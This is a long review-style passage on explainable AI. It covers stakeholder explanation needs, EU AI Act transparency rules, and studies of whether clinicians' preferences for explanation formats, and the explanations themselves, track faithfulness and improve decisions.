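In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) asked the same people about two programs and showed how much explanation needs depend on the system. The programs were Envilio, which helps engineers design electrical grids, and Microsoft Teams. The 13 participants all worked for the grid company Avacon Netz and had technical backgrounds. Each participant read 12 use-case tables, which list step by step what a user does and how the software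 responds, and noted every step that needed explaining.

The researchers counted 153 explanation needs, 105 for Envilio and 48 for Teams, although the Teams tables had slightly more steps. Unfamiliar terms and concepts made up 17% of the needs for Envilio and 10% for Teams, while privacy and security made up 4% for Envilio and 12.5% for Teams. Teams was well established at the company and Envilio was new, so the study can't separate the effect of the program from the effect of experience with it.

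Only 67 of the 153 needs concerned how the software behaves. Another 52 concerned how to operate it, which no feature attribution or circuit would explain. Neither program was studied as a machine-learning model, so these proportions may not apply to one, but a doctor with a new diagnostic tool presumably also has questions about how to use it.

When designing explanations, a person's role may still give a reasonable first guess at what explanation they need, since a developer and a patient probably differ more than two developers do. But to compare the variation between roles with the variation within them, researchers would need several people in each role working with the same system, and none of these studies had that.

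### How practitioners choose and check explanations

The people who produce explanations are stakeholders too. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that the field keeps inventing explanation methods without first defining what they are for. They surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, and the main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods.

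When asked why they chose a particular method, 52.9% of the 34 respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% said it was popular. Only 29.4% said rigorous research supported it. Respondents could give several reasons, so some may have wanted both convenience and rigour.

They could also give several answers about how they had checked that their explanations were correct.

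| Check | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether it was correct | 8.8% |

Agreement with experts is therefore already the most common check in this sample. It tests plausibility, so in the earlier pneumonia example experts would accept the heatmap of the lower lung and reject the faithful one, which highlights the corner label. Respondents who skipped the check because the explanation matched their expectations were also relying on plausibility, without asking an expert.

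Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge makes more sense when people already know the explanation is faithful. If a readable model relies on something an expert considers irrelevant, either the model is flawed or the expert has something to learn. Five of the nine respondents who used only readable models had made this comparison.

The percentages are rough. The 44.1% is 15 of 34 participants. They weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. About 71% worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

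The make-up of the sample probably also affected what respondents said explanations were for. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal, while the finance professionals treated it as a condition for using AI at all. A survey of bank employees would likely have given a very different figure.

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter in real work, but their data don't show this. They asked people which checks they had used, but not why they had left others out. Since 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, some may not have known which metric to use.

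### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

About three-quarters of the same 34 respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Some may be right without being able to prove it, but people can also feel helped by an explanation that misleads them.

Questionnaires about understanding have a similar weakness. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, used data from 1,440 participants to develop a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a model's input features. A refused applicant will probably know what "income" means, but "character" is vague. A bank could use the scale to learn that its customers find "character" confusing, but not to identify customers who wrongly think they understand it.

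What people ask for also depends on how researchers ask. Participants in Burgath and colleagues' study each reported about twelve needs in 40 to 50 minutes. According to the paper, an earlier online survey that used the same categories collected only about two per person. The use-case tables may have reminded people of real needs they would otherwise have forgotten, or prompted them to question steps that would never have troubled them in practice. Burgath and colleagues plan to test whether the needs arise when people use the software.

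In the LungX interviews, one of the employees who labelled scans said that, as a young doctor, they would compare their own findings with the model's and feel more confident if the two agreed. Another worry in the interviews was that less experienced doctors might trust LungX too much to seek a second opinion. The reassurance doctors want could make their diagnoses worse if they and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Clinicians' ratings of explanation formats can't rule this out either. That requires an experiment that compares decisions with and without the explanation.

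Stated needs are still useful evidence. If a bank's staff say they cannot read a plot, the bank has good reason to think the plot isn't helping them, but less reason to think the format they ask for instead would lead to better decisions.

### What European law requires for each audience

None of these studies included interviews with patients or refused loan applicants about what they wanted to know. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless gives people affected by some AI systems a right to an explanation, and gives the organisations that use those systems a right to different information.

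Article 13 concerns *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes those used in hiring and education. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that it also includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The company that provides such a system must make it transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output.

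Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer that made a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

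If a bank buys its credit model from a vendor, the vendor owes the bank an account of how the model works in general and where it tends to fail. That account wouldn't tell a refused applicant why the bank refused her, so the bank owes her an explanation of her own case, including how it used the model's output. Her explanation covers only one decision, so the bank couldn't learn from it how often the model is wrong. The Act therefore doesn't treat one explanation as enough for both the bank and the applicant, though it doesn't prescribe a method such as Shapley values or counterfactuals for either.

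The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list does not include software that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices. A patient might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from a hospital that used a diagnostic model, although the list does include systems for triaging emergency patients.

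According to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Article 13, so a vendor of credit models has until December 2027 to comply with it.

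When Article 86 applies is less clear. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties for high-risk systems, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands for everything the amendments did not postpone. On that reading, the right already exists. But it depends on the system counting as high-risk under Annex III, and a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for that category apply. An applicant the bank refuses before December 2027 may do better to rely on data-protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

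## Which explanations experts accept, and on what grounds

Some researchers have surveyed people about what they want from an explanation. Others have shown experts several explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rather use, and why. Nearly all the experts in these comparison studies work in medicine.

### Ratings and rankings

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, worked with ten doctors at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, Italy. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The models predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, using age, symptoms, blood tests, earlier illnesses and findings from a chest X-ray. Each doctor went through ten real cases and saw three explanations for each:

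- a chart of Shapley values (SHAP), showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards hospital or home;
- a small decision tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that fits a tree to cases resembling the patient's, which a doctor can read as if-then rules;
- a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the factors depend on one another, with probabilities attached.

The doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and on how well it helped them make a proper decision about the case, which Bergomi and colleagues call *actionability*. SHAP scored highest on both, and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings tended to rise together, with a rank correlation above 0.45 overall. But when emergency doctors rated the trees, the correlation was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero in a study this small. A tree that these doctors found easy to understand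 may therefore not have helped them decide.

The network's last-place ranking is hard to interpret. The chart and the tree both explained one complicated model, but the network was a separate model that was its own explanation. A doctor who gave it a low mark may have disliked the diagram or the model, or may have learned too little about it from the training video.

In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) surveyed 14 health professionals in Bangladesh about a model that estimates risk in pregnancy. The model includes 12 fuzzy-logic rules, which let a patient belong partly to a category, so a 22-year-old woman can count as both "young" and "optimal" in age. The rules produce a risk score, which the model uses as one of its eight features. For each of three cases (low, medium and high risk), participants chose between a hybrid explanation (the rules, SHAP values and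 the patient's measurements), SHAP values without the rules, and the risk score alone.

| Case | Hybrid | SHAP only | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium risk | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| High risk | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 2 |

Participants chose the hybrid in 30 of the 42 comparisons, or 71.4%. But the hybrid includes the SHAP values it was compared with, so these votes show only that people wanted more than SHAP alone. Nobody saw the rules without SHAP. The participants may have liked the rules, or they may have liked seeing the patient's measurements next to the risk, which they praised in their comments.

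Yesmin and colleagues report a chi-square test of independence between explanation type and preference, with χ² = 15.43 and p < 0.001. The published counts don't produce that χ² value. A chi-square statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the cells of a table, and it can be applied here in two obvious ways.

One is to test whether people's choices depended on the case. If they didn't, each case should get about 10 votes for the hybrid, 3.3 for SHAP and 0.7 for the score. The statistic is then 8.4 with 4 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.08, which is weak evidence that the case mattered. (Expected counts this small also make the test unreliable.) The other is to test whether the three formats were equally popular, with 14 votes expected for each:

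χ² = (16² + 4² + 12²) / 14 = 29.7, with 2 degrees of freedom and p < 0.001.

Yesmin and colleagues' conclusion depends on this second test, but the test treats the 42 answers as if they came from 42 people. Someone who prefers the hybrid for one patient will probably prefer it for the next. In the worst case, each person's three answers carry no more information than one, so the statistic falls by two-thirds, to 9.9, and p rises to about 0.007.

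The three formats were probably not equally popular, but that result is easy to get when one of them is a bare score that almost nobody wants. In the high-risk case, the hybrid beat SHAP by only 8 votes to 6, and 14 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 79% of the time. The participants also rated clarity at only about 3 out of 5, and all had less than five years' clinical experience.

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of these problems by collecting ratings for a combined explanation and for its parts. Its model reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and predicts whether the interviewee is at high risk of psychosis. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated the interpretability of seven explanation formats from 1 to 5.

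| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with words coloured by influence | 2.50 |
| Chart of influential symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart and one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

All seven formats start from Shapley values for the same kind of classifier, so the experts were mostly judging presentation. They clearly preferred sentences and narratives to isolated words. But the ratings of the top four formats did not differ significantly, so the study gives no good reason to choose the chart with a narrative over a few sentences from the interview summary.

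The narratives are also only indirectly about the classifier. A language model writes each narrative from an influential passage, and the narrative describes what the interviewee said, for example about recurrent guilt. A psychiatrist may find it clear because it reads like a case note.

No explanation format wins consistently across studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, covers 18 studies in which clinicians compared methods. Fourteen found a clear preference, but the preferred method varied. Counterfactuals beat LIME in the largest study, SHAP came first in another, and radiologists reading prostate scans rated every method poorly. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), by contrast, clinicians rated attributions 0.18 points higher than counterfactuals for improving their understanding of the model.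 That difference is small compared with the spread in the ratings for each format (a standard deviation of at least 0.9).

### Checking the explanation against one's own judgement

Interviews give a better idea of why experts accept an explanation. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. Several looked first at viral load and CD4 count (a measure of immune cells), which they already use to assess patients. One clinician said they might open the explanation if the tool's estimate differed from their own, but probably wouldn't if the two agreed.

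Consulting an explanation only when the doctor disagrees with the model is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss errors when the two agree. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the label in the corner of the scan, and the doctor also thinks the patient has pneumonia, she will never open the heatmap that would have exposed the shortcut. The clinician was also guessing about future behaviour, because the mock-up showed three prepared cases with preset risk levels.

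Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar attitude among 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own mental model of the patient. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals discussed Shapley values, counterfactuals and rules, and agreement with their own assessment was again a theme. Some misread the explanations, for instance by mistaking separate counterfactuals for successive steps.

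Rahman and colleagues also showed their participants conflicting explanations of the same alert. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the top factor, while the other didn't list it. Such conflicts didn't worry the participants much, provided the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion.

That is true of evidence about a patient, and these clinicians seem to have read the explanations as such evidence. It is less reassuring if the explanations are meant to describe what the model did. Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts, so their study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of an alert that might be false.

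In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five psychologists at a Danish online clinic assessed invented patients, then compared their assessments with a model's choice among four treatments and the reasons given for it. One psychologist saw no reason to distrust the model because everything fitted their own clinical judgement. Another said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then admitted that they and the model might both be wrong.

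Experts look for more than agreement. Several of the HIV clinicians wanted an explanation to name something they could act on. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, of which 15 percentage points came from homelessness, and said that social workers might be able to find the patient housing. But, as with the loan applicant's savings, an attribution doesn't show what changing the feature would achieve. The model also had no data on housing, so it couldn't have produced such a figure. One of the Danish psychologists was more cautious about such associations and wanted to know why an item mattered before giving it much weight.

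There is less evidence from outside medicine. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people customise attributions for a language model's answers. In its user study, people preferred human-made explanations to those from two automated methods 64% of the time. This fits the *CHiRPE* ratings, where grouping words into meaningful units helped, but it doesn't show that the raters checked the explanations against their own answers or were experts in the subject of the texts. Krishna and colleagues' participants, who knew machine learning but not necessarily criminal justice, did cite intuition in about a third of their reasons. Loan officers and judges may accept explanations on the same grounds as doctors, but none of these studies tested them.

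### When an explanation changes an expert's mind

Experts may consider an explanation even when they disagree with it. Four participants in Rahman and colleagues' study said that a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge their view, and one senior doctor said it would make them "rethink".

One of the patients Kelly and colleagues invented for their study was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists usually relied on total questionnaire scores, and his were all low, so they found him hard to assess. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and the main reason listed in the explanation was the patient's own statement that he had a phobia. Several of the psychologists had overlooked that answer, including one who said, "Oh, didn't see that".

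The psychologists were persuaded by a fact about the patient, his reported phobia, which they could check in his record. They still had to use their own judgement to recognise that a reported phobia is a good reason to treat someone for one. They might have been slower to change their minds if the explanation had cited a pattern across thousands of patients that no psychologist could check. Another psychologist didn't need the explanation to notice a possible phobia, having seen it in the plot of the model's prediction before reading any reasons.

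### Disagreement among experts

If experts judge explanations by their own views of a case, they will disagree about explanations whenever those views differ. In the Pavia study, each case went to two doctors with similar experience, one from each specialty. Bergomi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the two doctors' ratings matched. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three formats. Five pairs are too few to say much about doctors in general, and because the doctors in each pair came from different specialties, their disagreement could reflect personal taste, training or both.

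Specialty seemed to matter. The infectious-disease doctors preferred SHAP in 72% of their 50 choices, but the emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% of theirs and chose the tree in 36%. An emergency doctor who thought aloud while answering said the trees resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads.

The effect of seniority is less clear. Some of Rahman and colleagues' participants expected junior staff to need explanations more, since experienced clinicians can rely on their own judgement. But only two of the 14 raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three had worked for less than ten years. In Pavia, the more experienced doctors tended to agree with the model more often, which is surprising if they rely on their own judgement. Yesmin and colleagues suggest that junior clinicians may prefer rules and specialists may prefer detailed SHAP values,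 but they had no senior clinicians to test this on.

The same person may also want different explanations for different patients. Six of the intensive-care participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* also found that the case significantly affected how much the clinicians felt they understood.

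A hospital that wants to use "the explanation that experts choose" has to specify which experts and which cases. Researchers face the same problem when they score a model's explanation by how closely it matches one written by a human. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a single reference explanation can reduce several valid views to one standard. It also points out that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning behind it. Using explanations from several experts as references would preserve their disagreement, but somebody would still have to decide which explanation to display.

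### What the ratings leave out

Even if every expert approved an explanation, it might not be faithful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that tell professionals why a recommendation makes sense, and it puts plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. It acknowledges that someone still has to ensure that such explanations are faithful and valid in the field. An expert who checks an explanation against her own judgement can't ensure this, because she is testing only whether it is plausible.

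The preference studies did little to fill this gap. Fong and colleagues used an automated check and found that 6.76% of the statements in their narratives contradicted the source interview. But a narrative could match the interview perfectly and still misdescribe the classifier. Bergomi and colleagues checked that each explanation implied the same prediction as the model. SHAP passed in all 50 cases and the trees in 48, but SHAP's result was nearly guaranteed because Shapley values add up to the model's output by design.

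In the maternal-health study, SHAP ranked access to healthcare as the model's most important feature. Yesmin and colleagues had created that feature by adding synthetic scores based on public regional data. An explanation that named this feature could be faithful to the model and still be misleading about what endangers a pregnancy.

Approval is also weak evidence of good decisions. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the doctors agreed with 86% of them. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of those patients were probably borderline. Each doctor also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have encouraged trust in the rest. Bergomi and colleagues did not record what the doctors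 would have decided before seeing the predictions and explanations, so their study cannot show whether the explanations made them more likely to accept a mistake.

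## Whether expert judgement picks out good explanations

Experts' ratings of an explanation may have little to do with what they do next. Several research teams have therefore recorded experts' decisions with and without explanations, and some have also checked whether the decisions were right.

### Doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors vary widely in how they treat it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients whose records appeared on a computer screen. For each patient, the doctor chose how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. After four practice patients, each doctor treated 12 more, some with the records alone and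 others with one of three kinds of extra information:

- the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, a system that members of the team had built from the records of 17,083 patients;
- the same recommendation with an explanation, which listed five features of the patient.

The team gave different doctors different kinds of information for the same patient, to measure how far each kind moved their doses from those of doctors who had only the records.

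| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both AI conditions shifted the doses significantly, but adding the explanation made no difference. The sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret because they ignore direction. Doctors differ in the doses they choose anyway, so the shifts would be above zero even if every doctor had ignored the advice. Doctors took about 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have spent long studying it.

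Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by what experts report about them.

The conclusion is sensible, but this correlation is only modest support for it. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it helped her see that the recommendation didn't suit her patient, and so depart from it. Each doctor also gave only one rating for all the explanations. And since nobody knows the best dose for these patients, we can't tell from the experiment whether the doctors who followed the AI prescribed better than those who didn't.

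The explanation may also have left out what the doctors wanted to know. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The five listed features were the ones on which the patient came closest to the group's average. They help explain why the system put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get that much fluid. Several doctors commented that the features didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here, since an AI system may be valuable because it uses patterns that doctors don't recognise, and a faithful account of those patterns will then fail to persuade them. But some of the doctors may have found the features implausible because they expected reasons for the dose.

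### Heatmaps from a biased model

Diagnosis usually has a right answer, so researchers can test whether an explanation leads experts towards it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

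Each participant assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
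|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues can't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap was a sign of this bias, because it highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and not the lungs. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

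These clinicians surely knew that pneumonia doesn't occur in the collarbone. Chen, Feng and colleagues proved that an explanation can't reveal a model's mistakes to someone who has no relevant knowledge, and this experiment suggests that such knowledge isn't enough. A clinician also has to look at the heatmap, understand that the colours mark what the model used (not where the disease is), and give that more weight than the model's prediction. Accuracy scores alone don't show which of these steps failed. Jabbour thinks part of the problem is understanding what the explanation communicates.

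### Later trials and other experts

A recent trial found a better result for explanations from language models, which look quite different from heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which newer language models have since overtaken, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

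| Format | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column reflect whether the accompanying text was correct.)

Only the gain from the step-by-step format was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists can check an argument when they see its steps, and so catch the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this, since radiologists followed wrong advice less often with the argument than with the list, but about as often as with the bare diagnosis. These percentages also rest on only four to seven wrong answers per format.

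The step-by-step group also received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect, and radiologists with the list scored slightly higher (95.8% against 94.0%). They point out that this check excludes the cases where the advice differed most, and that radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The trial is promising evidence for step-by-step explanations, but it doesn't establish that they help radiologists spot mistakes.

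Radiologists found the AI similarly helpful in every format, although the step-by-step group was nearly ten points more accurate than the group with the list. This finding gives clearer support to Nagendran and colleagues' doubts about ratings.

In other trials, most of the benefit came from the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. In an emergency department that used a model with heatmaps on real patients, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. In a third study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

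Fraud analysts did no better with explanations than the doctors did. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports an experiment with the financial company Feedzai, whose analysts reviewed past online purchases. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent. None of the three explanation methods tested (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions compared with the model's score alone.

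A null result like this could mean that the analysts misused the explanations or that the explanations contained nothing useful. To help separate these possibilities, Chen and Talwalkar's group trains a second model to find the right answer from everything the analyst would see, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help even this model, it probably won't help a person much. The results for Feedzai agreed with the experiment on the analysts, which suggests that the analysts weren't at fault. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, at least some of the heatmaps contained the warning and people didn't act on it.

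Some trials report that explanations improve experts' accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. If the advice is always right, anything that makes people follow it more often, including a false explanation, will raise their accuracy.

### How often researchers measure decisions

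*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and observes that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. Of the last 274 papers on healthcare applications that the reviewers screened, they excluded 84 because no user had evaluated the system and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training judged predictions of breast cancer.

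*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives counts for its 51 studies, all of which involved clinicians.

| What the study assessed | Studies (of 51) | Measured it directly | Positive results among direct measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 41 | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 36 | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or accuracy | 36 | 34 | 23 (68%) |
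| Preference between explanations | 28 | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Practical usefulness | 23 | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 11 | 6 | 2 (33%) |

In medical imaging, researchers measure decisions about as often as they measure trust. The 68% rate of positive results probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. It cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, even though nearly all of that rise came from the predictions.

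The safety figures are more worrying but very uncertain, because they come from only six studies. One of the two negative results is from Bergomi and colleagues' experiment in Pavia, which couldn't show whether the explanations caused it. Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians.

Even a measure of understanding may record people's opinion of how well they understand. The same review mentions 27 ophthalmologists who often misjudged their own understanding of six kinds of AI output.

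### When a heatmap misses the expert's region

A researcher can have experts mark what matters in an image, instead of asking them for ratings, and compare their marks with the explanation. Saporta and colleagues (2022) did this for chest X-rays. Elangovan and Ting report that all seven heatmap methods in the study were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the clinically relevant findings, by a margin that varied with the disease.

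The radiologists marked where the disease was, but a faithful heatmap has to mark what the network used, so a mismatch between the two doesn't show that the seven methods explain the networks badly. For example, if a network calls a scan "pneumonia", a radiologist might outline a cloudy patch in the lower lung, but the network may have used another part of the scan.

| | Heatmap marks the patch | Heatmap marks the corner label |
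|---|---|---|
| **Network uses the patch** | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
| **Network uses the corner label** | Unfaithful but plausible | Faithful but implausible |

The radiologist can see whether the heatmap marks a medically relevant part of the image, but not whether it correctly shows which part the network used. If it marks the corner label, it may be a bad explanation of a network that uses the relevant part, or a good explanation of a network that relies on the label. The hospital needs a better heatmap in the first case and a better network in the second.

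To find the row, someone has to experiment on the network, for example by covering the label. Jabbour and colleagues knew what their age model was doing because they had built it. A radiologist who scored its heatmaps by their overlap with pneumonia would have given them a low score, even though the heatmaps gave a fairly good idea of what the model was doing.

The overlap can also be low when the network and the heatmap are both reasonable, because the network might use real signs of disease outside the outlined patch, or the heatmap might be too coarse to follow the outline. A method can also increase its overlap by becoming less faithful, as Qiu's combined heatmap did.

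Saporta and colleagues' comparison is still useful for a hospital that wants heatmaps to show doctors where to look, because a heatmap that misses the disease fails to do that, whatever the reason.

### Acceptance as a diagnostic test

An expert who accepts or rejects explanations works like a medical test for faithfulness, and we can evaluate her in the same way. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital has 100 explanations, of which 60 are faithful. A doctor accepts 48 of the 60 faithful ones and 28 of the 40 unfaithful ones. She has accepted 76 in total, and the share of them that is faithful is

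48 / 76 = 63%.

Of all the explanations she was given, 60% were faithful, so the hospital has learned almost nothing from her approval. Of the 24 she rejected, 12 were faithful.

Now suppose a second doctor accepts the same 48 faithful explanations but only 8 of the unfaithful ones. The share becomes

48 / 56 = 86%.

The two doctors recognise faithful explanations equally well and differ only in how often they accept unfaithful ones. The first doctor approves more explanations overall (76 against 56), so a high approval rate does not show that the explanations are good.

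In general, let p be the share of explanations that are faithful, s the chance that the expert accepts a faithful one, and a the chance that she accepts an unfaithful one. Then

share of accepted explanations that are faithful = ps / (ps + (1 − p)a).

Her approval raises this share above p only if s is greater than a. Both doctors have s = 0.8, but a is 0.7 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

To measure s and a for real experts, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they have already established by a stated test, and they need to ask the experts about the explanation separately from the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues made a good start by planting a known defect in a model, but their accuracy figures are for diagnoses and don't measure either rate.

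### Confirmation bias and over-reliance

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Kelly and colleagues heard something close to this from the psychologist who trusted a model more because it agreed with them. An expert with this bias accepts plausible explanations. This works reasonably well if the model uses the same evidence as she does, because most faithful explanations will then be plausible, so s will be high.

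If the model relies on a shortcut, its faithful explanations will look wrong to her. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she accepts only 12 of the 60 faithful explanations because the other 48 highlight the corner label, and accepts 28 of the 40 unfaithful ones because they highlight the lungs. Only 30% of the explanations she accepts are then faithful, compared with about 60% if the hospital had chosen at random. Her expertise would be very valuable, though, if she treated the 48 implausible explanations as a reason to investigate the model.

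*Over-reliance* means following a system's advice when one should reject it. In a study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, 50 general practitioners received wrong AI advice about a skin problem, and only 10% disagreed with it. An expert who accepts everything has s = a = 1, so 60% of the explanations she accepts are faithful, the same share as before she judged them.

The two biases can have opposite effects on the same person. Confirmation bias should have made the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study suspicious when the heatmap for a pneumonia prediction highlighted bones, but many of them seem to have relied on the prediction anyway.

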